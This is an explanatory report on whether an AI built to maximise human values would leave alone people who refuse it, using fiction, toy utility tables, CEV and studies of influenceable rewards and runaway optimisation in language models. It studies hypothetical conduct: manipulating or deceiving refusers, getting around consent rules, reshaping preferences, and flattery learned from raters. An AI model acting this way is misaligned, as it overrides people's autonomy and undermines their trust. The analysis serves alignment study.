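# Can an AI built to satisfy human values coexist with people who refuse its help?

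## The question, and four kinds of people the AI cannot simply help

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Some alignment proposals would give a very capable AI the single broad goal of bringing about what people value. In this report, a value-satisfying AI is a powerful AI with this goal and a stated way of combining different people's values.

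Some people do not want what such an AI offers. One person wants no help, another wants the AI gone, and a third wants a neighbour to suffer. These wants are human values too, in the sense that people hold them and care about them, so an AI that serves human values cannot dismiss them. The problem lies in the AI's goal and the people it concerns, so it would remain even if the engineers succeeded and the AI pursued the goal they gave it.

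### Turning values into a score

Before a machine can pursue the satisfaction of values, someone has to define what counts as more or less of it. The standard tool is a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The number measures how far the person gets what they want, which can differ from how pleasant they feel. If a man would rather know that his wife is leaving him, the outcome in which he knows gets a higher number, even though knowing makes him less cheerful.

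The sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, as well as their order. Suppose Ana has a bad back. Life as it is scores 2 for her, partial relief scores 7, and a full cure scores 10. A doctor offers her either certain partial relief or an operation with an even chance of curing her and an even chance of changing nothing. The operation is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 on average, so Ana takes the partial relief. If partial relief had scored only 5, she would have chosen the operation. So the numbers measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another by the risks she would take to get it. The scale's zero point and the size of its units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, would not change her choices.

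There is room for argument about where the numbers should come from. They could follow what people say, what they choose, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is the idea behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Whatever the source, an AI that serves many people then needs a way to combine them. The simplest is to add. If *u*₁(*x*) is the first person's score for outcome *x*, *u*₂(*x*) the second person's, and so on up to the *n*th, the total score of the outcome is

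*T*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*).

Dividing by *n* gives the average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as long as the same people exist in all of them.

It also matters what the AI does with the total. A maximiser always picks the option that scores highest on its goal. Economists contrast it with a satisficer, which looks for an option above some threshold and stops there. Someone who needs a flat and takes the first one with two bedrooms and a tolerable rent is satisficing. A maximiser would go on to view every flat in the city, unless the viewings took too much time or effort. Even when it has very probably given everybody what they want, a maximiser can still raise its expected score by reducing the small chance that it has not. It therefore has no reason to stop unless its goal also penalises further effort or interference.

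### Two stories about help that does not stop

Writers of fiction reached the problem early. Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, follows Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Sleek black robots arrive to compete with his, all run by one central brain on a distant planet under a Prime Directive "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for service. He answers that he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself, and the robot tells him that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. The robots take over police work and plan to have a robot drive every car, since driving is dangerous. Later they forbid suicide and operate on the brains of people who resist. Underhill learns that his lodger, Sledge,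 invented the robots after a war destroyed his planet. The two men try to destroy the central brain with a beam weapon and fail. The robots operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of his past and says he is happy. Underhill rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* also compares the two and finds that both writers' robots follow much the same rules.

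"Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 story by a writer who goes by Iceman, gives the machine a better goal and a rule about consent. According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI called Celestia to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Celestia learns to upload people, which means moving their minds into the game's world and destroying their bodies. It may do this only if they agree, and it may not coerce them. But the agreement need not be informed, and saying the right words is enough; the story hints that Celestia gets one character drunk to make him easier to persuade. Celestia may also arrange events so that people come to agree. As more of them leave for the game, the world outside loses the workers it depends on. A TV Tropes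 contributor wrote that anyone who holds out can kill themselves, give in, or live with the offers for good without once agreeing, even in anger. The last man on Earth holds out until he dies, and Celestia then turns the planet into computer hardware.

A badly chosen goal may explain the disaster in Williamson's story, since the Prime Directive aims to keep people safe rather than give them what they value, and it has no place for Underhill's wish to look after himself. That explanation does not work for Iceman's story, where the goal includes people's own values. There, Celestia treats a refusal only as a limit on the means it may use, which gives it a strong reason to look for a way around the limit. The consent rule restricts what Celestia may do to a person today, but leaves it free to spend the next forty years trying to change that person's answer.

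Iceman has since warned readers not to take the story as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman pointed out that the plot needs a machine that maximises a formal utility function, and that no existing system had such a function, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and OpenAI's GPT language models. This is a fair point about engineering, and a reason to be careful with any argument that goes from "the AI has a goal" to "the AI will never stop". But anyone who builds a system to bring about what people want, by whatever method, still has to decide what it should do about Underhill.

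### Refusers, objectors, hostile preferences and unsatisfiable ones

Underhill begins the story as a refuser, a person who does not want the AI's help but makes no demand about others. An everyday example is an old farmer who is going deaf and will not wear a hearing aid, but has no opinion on whether his neighbours should wear theirs. It seems the AI could give him what he wants by leaving him alone. The puzzle is whether a machine with the goal of satisfying values would do that when it can tell how much better he would hear with the aid.

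An objector wants no such AI to exist, or none to govern anyone, whatever it offers. She is like a villager who does not want a casino in her village. Free chips would not win her over, and neither would a promise that she never has to go inside, because she objects to the casino being there at all. The AI cannot satisfy an objector just by leaving her alone; it would have to shut down or, if she objects only to its governing, give up power over everyone, and then the people who wanted its help would lose it.

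Refusal can turn into objection. Underhill at first asks only to keep his business and take care of himself, but by the end he is helping Sledge aim a weapon at the robots' home planet. His change of mind is sensible, because a refuser who learns that the machine will override his refusal has good reason to want it gone. So the number of objectors an AI faces depends partly on how it treats refusers and whether they can believe its promises.

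A hostile preference is a desire, for its own sake, for someone else to do badly. A man whose brother cheated him over a will wants the brother's restaurant to fail, even though he would gain nothing from it. The owner of the restaurant across the street also hopes it fails, but only because he wants its customers. If an AI sent him more customers from somewhere else, he would no longer care whether it failed. The AI can't satisfy the cheated man this way. Unless what he wants changes, it can satisfy him only if his brother does badly.

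Finally, some preferences are unsatisfiable, meaning that no outcome can meet them. A preference can contradict itself, as when a woman wants her birthday party to be a complete surprise but also wants to approve the guest list. It can have no upper limit, as when a collector always wants one more stamp, so an AI that maximises his satisfaction would never finish. Or it can conflict with another person's preference, as when two runners each want to win the same race outright. Either wish could be met on its own, but no amount of intelligence or wealth would let the AI satisfy both.

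These categories overlap. The same person may refuse help with their health, object to the AI's role in government and hate a relative. The objector's wish also conflicts with the wishes of everyone who wants the AI, so these wishes cannot all be satisfied, even though each is coherent. The categories are still worth separating because a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov

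Suppose a town has four residents. Ana wants the AI's help. Ben refuses it for himself but does not mind if others accept it. Cleo objects to the AI's existence. Dov wants Ana to suffer. The AI can bring about four outcomes, and each resident scores them from 0 to 10. One outcome, "No AI", includes the case where the AI already exists and shuts itself down.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov | Total |
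|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| AI helps those who accept and leaves Ben alone | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| AI helps everyone, Ben included | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| AI leaves Ben alone and harms Ana as Dov wishes | 0 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

By stipulation, Cleo's and Dov's scores depend only on whether the AI exists or on how others fare. Cleo has 10 without the AI, 1 when it exists, and 0 when it overrides Ben. Dov's score rises as Ana's life gets worse, from 3 when she thrives to 5 when she struggles and 10 when she is wretched. Ben is only a refuser because he has 8 in every outcome where the AI leaves him alone, whatever happens to the others.

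An AI that maximises this total shuts itself down, because the total is 25 without it and 22 with it. Its existence has value only through the residents' scores, and when it runs, Cleo loses nine points and Dov loses two, while Ana gains only eight.

If a second Ana moves to town, with the same scores as the first, the total without the AI rises to 27 and the total with voluntary help rises to 32, so the AI stays. (Forcing help on Ben now gives 24. Harming the first Ana while helping the second gives 29.) Cleo's objection is as strong as before and still unanswered, but adding one more person who wants help has outweighed it. An objector whose protection rests on a sum can lose it whenever the population changes, and a capable AI might be able to change the population itself. If a maximiser could make a second Ana, and its rule counted her, it would have no need to shut down. Celestia does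 something close to this in Iceman's story. It creates new minds that are content with the lives it designs for them, and TV Tropes reports that, by the author's own account, it values them as much as humans.

Replacing the maximiser with a satisficer does not settle Cleo's case, because the outcome depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. In the original town, "No AI" scores 25 and voluntary help scores 22. Both are good enough if the threshold is 20, so the rule permits either. At a threshold of 24, voluntary help no longer qualifies and the AI must be removed.

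The scores are invented, and different ones would give different results. A deeper problem with the last column is that economists and philosophers dispute whether one person's scores can be compared with another's at all. The size of a point is arbitrary for each person, as it was for Ana and her back. If we halve all of Cleo's numbers, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order and accepts the same gambles. But the total without the AI falls to 20, while the total with voluntary help falls only to 21.5, so the AI stays. The two totals are equal when one of Cleo's points counts for two-thirds of anyone else's, and her choices can't show whether her points count for more or less than that. Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 10 is also a choice about how to compare people, because it treats the strongest feelings of a placid person as equal to those of a passionate one.

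The choice between forcing help on Ben and leaving him alone needs no such comparison. In the table, Ana and Dov score the same either way, while Ben and Cleo do worse when the AI forces its help on him. However anyone rescales the residents' numbers, forcing help on Ben benefits nobody in this town, as long as Ben goes on wanting what he wants now. The choice between voluntary help and no AI does require a comparison. Ana does better with voluntary help and Cleo does better with no AI, so the AI cannot choose without some view about whose claim should prevail.

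## The view that a maximiser will not leave refusers alone

Forcing help on Ben gains nothing as long as his wants stay the same. But people's wants change, and a capable AI could encourage the change. The pessimistic view is that a maximiser would do this to Ben and keep trying until he had the best life it could give him.

### The gap that never closes

Suppose Ben has 8 points out of 10 when the AI leaves him alone, and he loses the other two because of a bad hip that the AI could mend. He would like a better hip, but he cares much more about managing without the AI, so forced treatment would take him down to 1. If he came to welcome the treatment, he would have 10.

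A satisficer that counted 7 points as enough for anybody would stop there. A maximiser counts every shortfall, however small, so it compares the expected gain from each possible attempt to win Ben over with the points that would be lost by making it. Say the scores are for one year and Ben has forty years to live. His agreement is then worth 2 × 40 = 80 points. An attempt with a one per cent chance of success is worth 0.8 points on average, so the AI will make it if fewer points than that would be lost and nothing better is available. If the attempt fails, another is worth about as much, because the gap is still there. If each attempt had a one per cent chance regardless of earlier failures, trying once a day would win Ben over within a year with probability 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent.

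In practice Ben would get sick of constant visits, which would spoil his days and lower the total the maximiser is trying to raise. The two-hundredth visit is also less likely to persuade him than the first. So the maximiser would probably look for something that works better than nagging.

The argument works only if being left alone gives Ben less than the full 10. If it gave him 10, the AI could gain nothing by changing his mind, though it might still keep checking that he was at 10.

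### Ways to close it

Persuasion is the mildest way to try to change a refuser's mind. The AI could truthfully tell Ben about people whose hips it has repaired, and few would object to one such conversation. But a maximiser chooses the speaker, the timing and the wording to get him to accept. For example, it might wait until he has fallen on the stairs and then have his daughter raise the subject.

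It could also make refusing harder without trying to change Ben's opinions. If everyone else in town goes to the AI, the local doctor runs out of patients and retires, and Ben has to travel sixty miles to see another. Nobody has forced him to do anything. The AI may not have to plan this, since it can happen as a side effect of helping the others. But a maximiser has no reason to prevent it if the added difficulty makes Ben more likely to give in.

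Deception is less useful than it looks, because the score measures whether Ben gets what he wants, and he can be wrong about that. If the AI secretly treated his hip, he would wrongly believe he was managing without its help, and a correct score would drop just as it would if the treatment were open. A lie raises the score when it changes what Ben wants or gets him to agree to treatment. For example, the AI could falsely tell him that he will be in a wheelchair by Christmas. Secret treatment also raises the score if the AI works it out from what Ben says about his life.

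A maximiser could also change a refuser's preference directly, with drugs, surgery or years of carefully chosen company. The robots in Williamson's story do this to Sledge, who afterwards says he is happy. No sharp line separates this from persuasion, since a good argument also changes what people want. One difference is that Ben can check an argument and reject it.

The AI can also change who is there to satisfy. Cleo scores 1 when the AI runs and leaves Ben alone. If she moved away and a newcomer who scored 10 took her place, the town's total would rise from 22 to 31 without anyone changing their mind. The AI could also replace people like Cleo without driving her out, by advising parents who asked which embryos were likely to grow into cheerful, trusting adults. After a few generations there might be nobody like her left.

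### Getting consent at the lowest cost

The obvious remedy, forbidding the AI to help anyone who has not agreed, gives a maximiser a reason to get Ben to say yes so that it can treat him. It will use whichever permitted method leaves the expected total highest.

Suppose that Ben's agreement would add two points, and that the AI has two ways to seek it. An honest talk with him loses no points and works one time in ten. Letting the local clinic close makes him half a point worse off for certain but works nine times in ten. The talk is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, and letting the clinic close is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3. The AI tries the talk first, because it loses nothing by trying, and lets the clinic close when the talk fails. If its makers notice and add a rule about clinics, it moves on to the next best route. To prevent this, they would have to foresee every objectionable route, because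 the AI can use any that they miss.

Celestia's consent rule in "Friendship is Optimal" has the same weakness. According to TV Tropes, she knows enough psychology and has enough influence over the world to get almost anyone to agree to upload, however reluctant they were at first. She also lets a man die without medical aid while she is still trying to talk him into uploading. A contributor to TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts, defends this as the best move under game theory. The reasoning might be that if Celestia healed people who refused, they could hold out for longer, and everyone else would learn that refusing carried little risk. By withholding treatment she may lose one man, but she gives everyone who hears of it a stronger reason to agree. The consent rule does not prevent this, because she has done nothing to him.

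Even someone who keeps refusing can be useful to Celestia. TV Tropes summarises a spin-off story, "Always Say No", in which a former soldier named Greg refuses to upload. Celestia enlists him to travel through the ruins of the old world and reach people who are now willing to upload but can't get to a centre by themselves. Meanwhile, she keeps trying to get him to upload too.

A stricter rule could require that people be sober, well informed and free from any pressure the AI had created. This would rule out the worst of Celestia's methods, and her makers should certainly have tried it. But a maximiser would still look for the easiest way to produce an agreement that met all the conditions.

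### Twelve points or forty

We can add a fifth outcome to the residents' table, in which the AI changes people's minds until all four are content. Ben is glad of the help, Cleo is glad the AI exists, and Dov wishes Ana well. The table shows two scores for this outcome, one based on people's preferences before the change and one based on their preferences after it. It also includes two of the earlier outcomes for comparison.

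| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| AI helps those who accept and leaves Ben alone | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| AI changes minds, scored by earlier preferences | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| AI changes minds, scored by later preferences | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

This is the worst of the five outcomes by the earlier preferences, below even forcing help on Ben, which totals 14. By the later preferences, it has the highest total possible for four people on a ten-point scale. The last two rows describe the same events, and the AI already knows both sets of preferences, so it can't decide between the rows by learning more about the town. Someone has to tell it whether to count the preferences of the people who live there now or of the people they will become.

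A compromise between the earlier and later preferences gives Ben little protection. If the two have equal weight, the fifth outcome scores (12 + 40) ÷ 2 = 26, which just beats having no AI. Judging each year by the preferences people hold in that year protects him no better. Suppose the change takes a year, which scores 12, and every later year scores 40, while having no AI scores 25 every year. The AI that changes minds is ahead by 52 to 50 after two years and by 372 to 250 after ten.

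The later preferences should probably count for something, even though the AI made them. School, marriage, grief and therapy also change people's preferences, and few people think a woman's life at forty has gone badly just because it would have appalled her at fifteen.

### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied a general form of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They began with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the agent collects a reward. Its task is to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Carroll and colleagues added the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences. An action can change θ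 as well as *s*, and each θ has its own way of assigning rewards.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, and gives the first showing a reward of −100. But that showing makes him a believer, and he then gives each further showing +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. The old Bob thinks the AI should never show him this material and the new Bob thinks it always should, so no plan is best by both sets of preferences. They call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

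Write *r*(θ, *t*) for the reward of step *t* as judged by state of mind θ. If the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, it maximises

*r*(θ₀, 0) + *r*(θ₁, 1) + *r*(θ₂, 2) + …

For Bob this comes to −100 + 100 + 100 + …, so by the third step it has paid to convert him. If the AI goes by his starting preferences throughout, it maximises

*r*(θ₀, 0) + *r*(θ₀, 1) + *r*(θ₀, 2) + …

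and it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues compared these two definitions of alignment with six others, and found a fault in each.

| Definition | Whose preferences the AI goes by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It can pay to change people early and collect the higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
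| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may hold people to old preferences, or make them miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people to grow beyond what they would have become anyway, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
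| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Some manipulation pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer holds to be correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only thing the AI can do |

Several of these are close to existing practice. Engineers train some recommender systems to maximise clicks over time, which resembles real-time reward because users click according to their tastes at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to rate an answer after reading it and then train the model towards highly rated answers, which is more like final reward. This may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer that wins the rater over gets a good rating even if it does so through flattery.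 Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

Making the AI short-sighted could stop it from converting Bob, which raises its score only after a few steps, but it wouldn't prevent influence that raises the score immediately. A result proved by Carroll and colleagues seems to support the first point. Suppose a person can change irreversibly from one state of mind to another. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI using real-time scoring will always favour the change once it plans far enough ahead. Clickbait, however, gets the click today and loses the reader's trust later, so only an AI that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

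The ParetoUD definition is the most protective of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: the AI's plan must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve according to some of those preferences without making it worse according to others. Neither converting Ben nor forcing help on him would pass, because both are worse than inaction according to his current preferences. But few other plans pass either, and in Bob's case inaction is the only one left. If we applied the same test to the four residents, letting each veto any plan that was worse than having no AI, Cleo would veto everything.

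Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to show that each definition can fail, so we can't infer from them how often it would. They also assumed that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences will develop, which makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is good. Bob's figures would fit a patient who dreads a course of therapy and is later glad of every session. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. They are right that people do this, but a friend who helps you is not usually searching for whatever would score best on a rule.

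### Scoring by the preferences people started with

One reply is to accept initial reward despite its faults. Judged by the residents' current preferences, changing their minds is the worst of the five outcomes, so the AI has no reason to do it. Ben is safe as long as the AI judges outcomes by his old preferences.

Suppose that at eighty, with nobody pressing him, Ben decides he wants the AI to mend his hip after all. An AI that judges outcomes by what he wanted at sixty would refuse, and might even try to persuade him to return to his old view. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They doubt that asking people again from time to time would be enough to prevent it, because someone whom the AI has held to his old preferences may just repeat them.

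The incentive to change people doesn't always go away, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it won't make him happy. An AI that goes by his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved. Going by initial preferences works fairly well for someone like Ben, who just wants the AI to stay away, but badly for people whose ambitions would change them.

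### Whether existing systems behave like this

In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, written for the story's eleventh anniversary, Iceman's own reply was to call it a product of its time that had not predicted how things turned out. A decade earlier, people had imagined an AI that would reason with symbols, try to maximise a utility function and rewrite its own source code to become more intelligent.

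If existing systems do not maximise a utility function, the argument about Ben is no longer certain. A maximiser will necessarily keep trying to close the remaining gap, but the prediction that another kind of system will do the same could be false. Training gives some reason to take the prediction seriously. When engineers train a recommender system for clicks, the training favours whatever brings in more of them, including changes in users' tastes, even if the finished system does not itself maximise anything.

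*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how language models behave when they have a goal with a clear limit. It put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four simple text simulations. In one, the model had to hold a level near a target while random events pushed it up or down. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but if the level strayed more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Another simulation had two independent levels of this kind. In a third, the model divided up to ten units per step between two running totals, where each extra unit was worth less than the last and there was a penalty for imbalance between the totals. In the fourth, the model harvested a resource that grew back faster when more of it was left. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation, and at every step it could see its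 whole history and its points for each objective.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to hold. With two levels, some runs started well and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to the target of 100 for 41 steps, then began to overfill one of them and finished 227 units too high. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units in a single step. By then the level was 10,984 units above the target. In one run of the dividing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one total from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 against 154. A hint about the need for balance improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 1,105 against 125. There was no such runaway in the harvesting task, where GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat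 too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published striking runs but no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs went well to the end and that models that went wrong usually did not recover. They did most of the research at a hackathon in early 2025.

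A maximiser of the points would have stopped at the target and stayed there. When GPT-4o mini added 325 units in one step, it earned 325 points for them and lost more than 100,000 for the excess, so the overfilling resembles Celestia's behaviour only superficially. Pihlakas and Kuriakose listed several possible explanations, including a tendency to fall back on maximising when uncertain. A later abstract for *BioBlue* puts forward another explanation from their list, that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions and lost track of the instructions. The run of 15, 20, 25, 30 fits that well. The researchers could not say why it happened only when there was more than one objective.

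It is just as hard to tell from other tests whether models have a drive to maximise. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models tuned physics simulations, and every attempt counted against them. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some had a good enough answer early but kept looking for the best one, despite clear instructions about the penalty, while others stopped too soon. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People given the same task explored gradually and went different ways, whereas most of the models either settled on one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers ran agents 18 times without giving them a task, and no agent asked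 for greater capabilities. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent without a goal has nothing to use greater capabilities for.

A system's behaviour may also be a poor guide to its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established way to attribute goals to language model agents reliably. It studies a model finding its way across a grid, and treats it as necessary to examine the model's internal workings as well as its moves.

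We can't infer much from this about stronger systems. The two models in *BioBlue* date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also left open how to test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and learn more from rewards during training. A better model might stop overfilling the level, since overfilling loses points. That would help with any goal whose score is highest at a sensible target. But in Ben's case the score is highest when he changes his mind, so a system better at getting points would also be better at overcoming his refusal.

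## The view that respecting a refusal is part of satisfying values

The maximiser's campaign to win Ben over looked worthwhile because the calculation included a value for his hip but none for the campaign itself. But Ben wants to run his own life, including making up his own mind without a machine timing his daughter's visits. Judged by his present preferences, he would lose all 8 of his points each year if the campaign succeeded. That is a loss of 320 over forty years, compared with a gain of 80 in the earlier calculation. Because success is what causes the loss, a higher chance of success makes the attempt worse.

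The strongest case for coexistence starts from the fact that people care about running their own lives, some more than they care about their health. An AI that satisfied all their values would therefore hold back wherever they wanted it to, without needing a separate consent rule like Celestia's. If Ben's wish to be left alone is part of the AI's goal, the AI gains nothing by getting around it, even if he would never find out.

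The AI still has to learn that Ben cares about this, and how much. Yudkowsky would have it work out what people would want if they understood more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would have it start out unsure of what people want and learn from what they do, including their refusals.

### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond he wants. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is to get the diamond. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition.

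Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, but only as far as those wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says Steve is a danger to others. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred wishes he were someone who doesn't hate. CEV should also count only the desires that people would want it to count. Ben could want it to count his desire for independence and ignore his fear of hospitals.

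Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. Ben's volition has a lot of spread if, were he better informed, he might equally well accept the treatment or turn it down. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. It is short if Ben would agree as soon as he heard that the repair took ten minutes, medium if he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and long if he would find it incomprehensible.

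### Slow to say yes, quick to hear no

Coherence, Yudkowsky's word for agreement, is high when many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity can lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific, and distance, spread and muddle would weaken support for an action much faster than opposition to it. Suppose our distant future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive today could follow. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they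 have. By the same rule, the AI could not treat Ben just because a remote, much wiser version of him would be delighted. But if Ben wanted a surgeon to fuse the joint beyond repair, his wiser self's objection might be enough for the AI to stop him.

When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should leave the question open and either call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site about alignment, says that if people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and stay out of the choice of toppings. If people seem to agree about nothing, the designers have probably picked a silly way to extrapolate their wishes.

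Arbital's page also discusses a person whose preferences are circular. She prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits her, because each topping would need a higher number than itself. Arbital suggests several ways an AI could still help her. It could offer all three toppings at once and give her the one she picks, or give her the one she would enjoy most. It could let her choose her own toppings and just make sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza. Or it could work out what she would ask for if she knew her preferences were circular, and return to a simpler method if her answer depended on how the AI explained this. It would not help to refuse to deal with her, or to serve pepperoni to a vegetarian because she would like the taste.

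A contradictory preference doesn't necessarily prevent an AI from satisfying someone's values. If a woman wants a surprise party but also wants to approve the guest list, a sensible friend could still give her a good birthday.

### Rules in place of managed lives

Yudkowsky imagined that CEV would choose background rules instead of arranging every detail of people's lives. These would work like laws of nature, such as the existing rule that people grow weaker with age and die. The new rules should be few and clear enough for people to learn them all and use them for their own purposes. He also guessed that people would want CEV to satisfice, giving humanity emergency first aid without doing humanity's work for it.

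Yudkowsky's later essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) explains why constant help might be a loss even to someone like Ana, who wants help. Suppose an AI makes sure that you have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you only $250. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to how much you have. Now suppose that the AI gives you a million dollars whatever you do, and then leaves. It has helped you far more, but every dollar you earn now adds to what you have.

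| What the AI does | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 and leaves | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

An AI that maximises the satisfaction of human values would make up any shortfall it found in a person's life. Yudkowsky thought that people have a real preference against an outside agent steering their lives this closely, and that an AI should respect it. He also worried that people who know help will always come may stop using their own strength, as some children with large trust funds do. Pretending that no help was coming would not solve the problem, because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

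His remedy was again a world with better rules. Gravity doesn't adjust to anybody's needs, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes instead of praying to it. One reader doubted that the improved rules could be so simple. He or she argued that rules that reliably gave people better lives might be complicated enough to amount to a mind, and then everyone would be living under a friendly alien intelligence. One reply was that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because judges think much as they do, though beings cleverer than humans would be harder to predict.

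Background rules also create a difficulty for people who refuse help. Ben can turn away a machine, but he can't opt out of a law of nature under which worn joints grow back. He loses nothing if he only dislikes the fuss, but if he objects to having a hip that the AI mended, he gets what he refused without anyone having asked him.

### The rules Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky demoted many of these rules in the same 2004 paper. He decided he had confused the question of how the AI should start with the question of what sort of world would be nice to live in. He now meant CEV only as a starting procedure that would work out what people wanted to replace it with. He moved the background rules to the second question because they were guesses and would be hard to remove once engineers had built them in.

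He did the same with the rules that gave "no" more weight than "yes". If the starting procedure was a bad one, those rules might stop people from replacing it, since it is hard to get rid of compromise if you have to compromise on how to do it. He allowed that the starting procedure might still include them if they did not make it too hard to change. But Ben could be certain of their protection only if people's extrapolated wishes brought them back.

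### The exit, and who can open it

In Yudkowsky's proposal, if people's extrapolated wishes are against having an AI act on them, the system replaces itself with something people do want or shuts down in an orderly way. He thought this better than an added safety clause because it follows from the system's goal of doing what people would want, which could include getting rid of the system.

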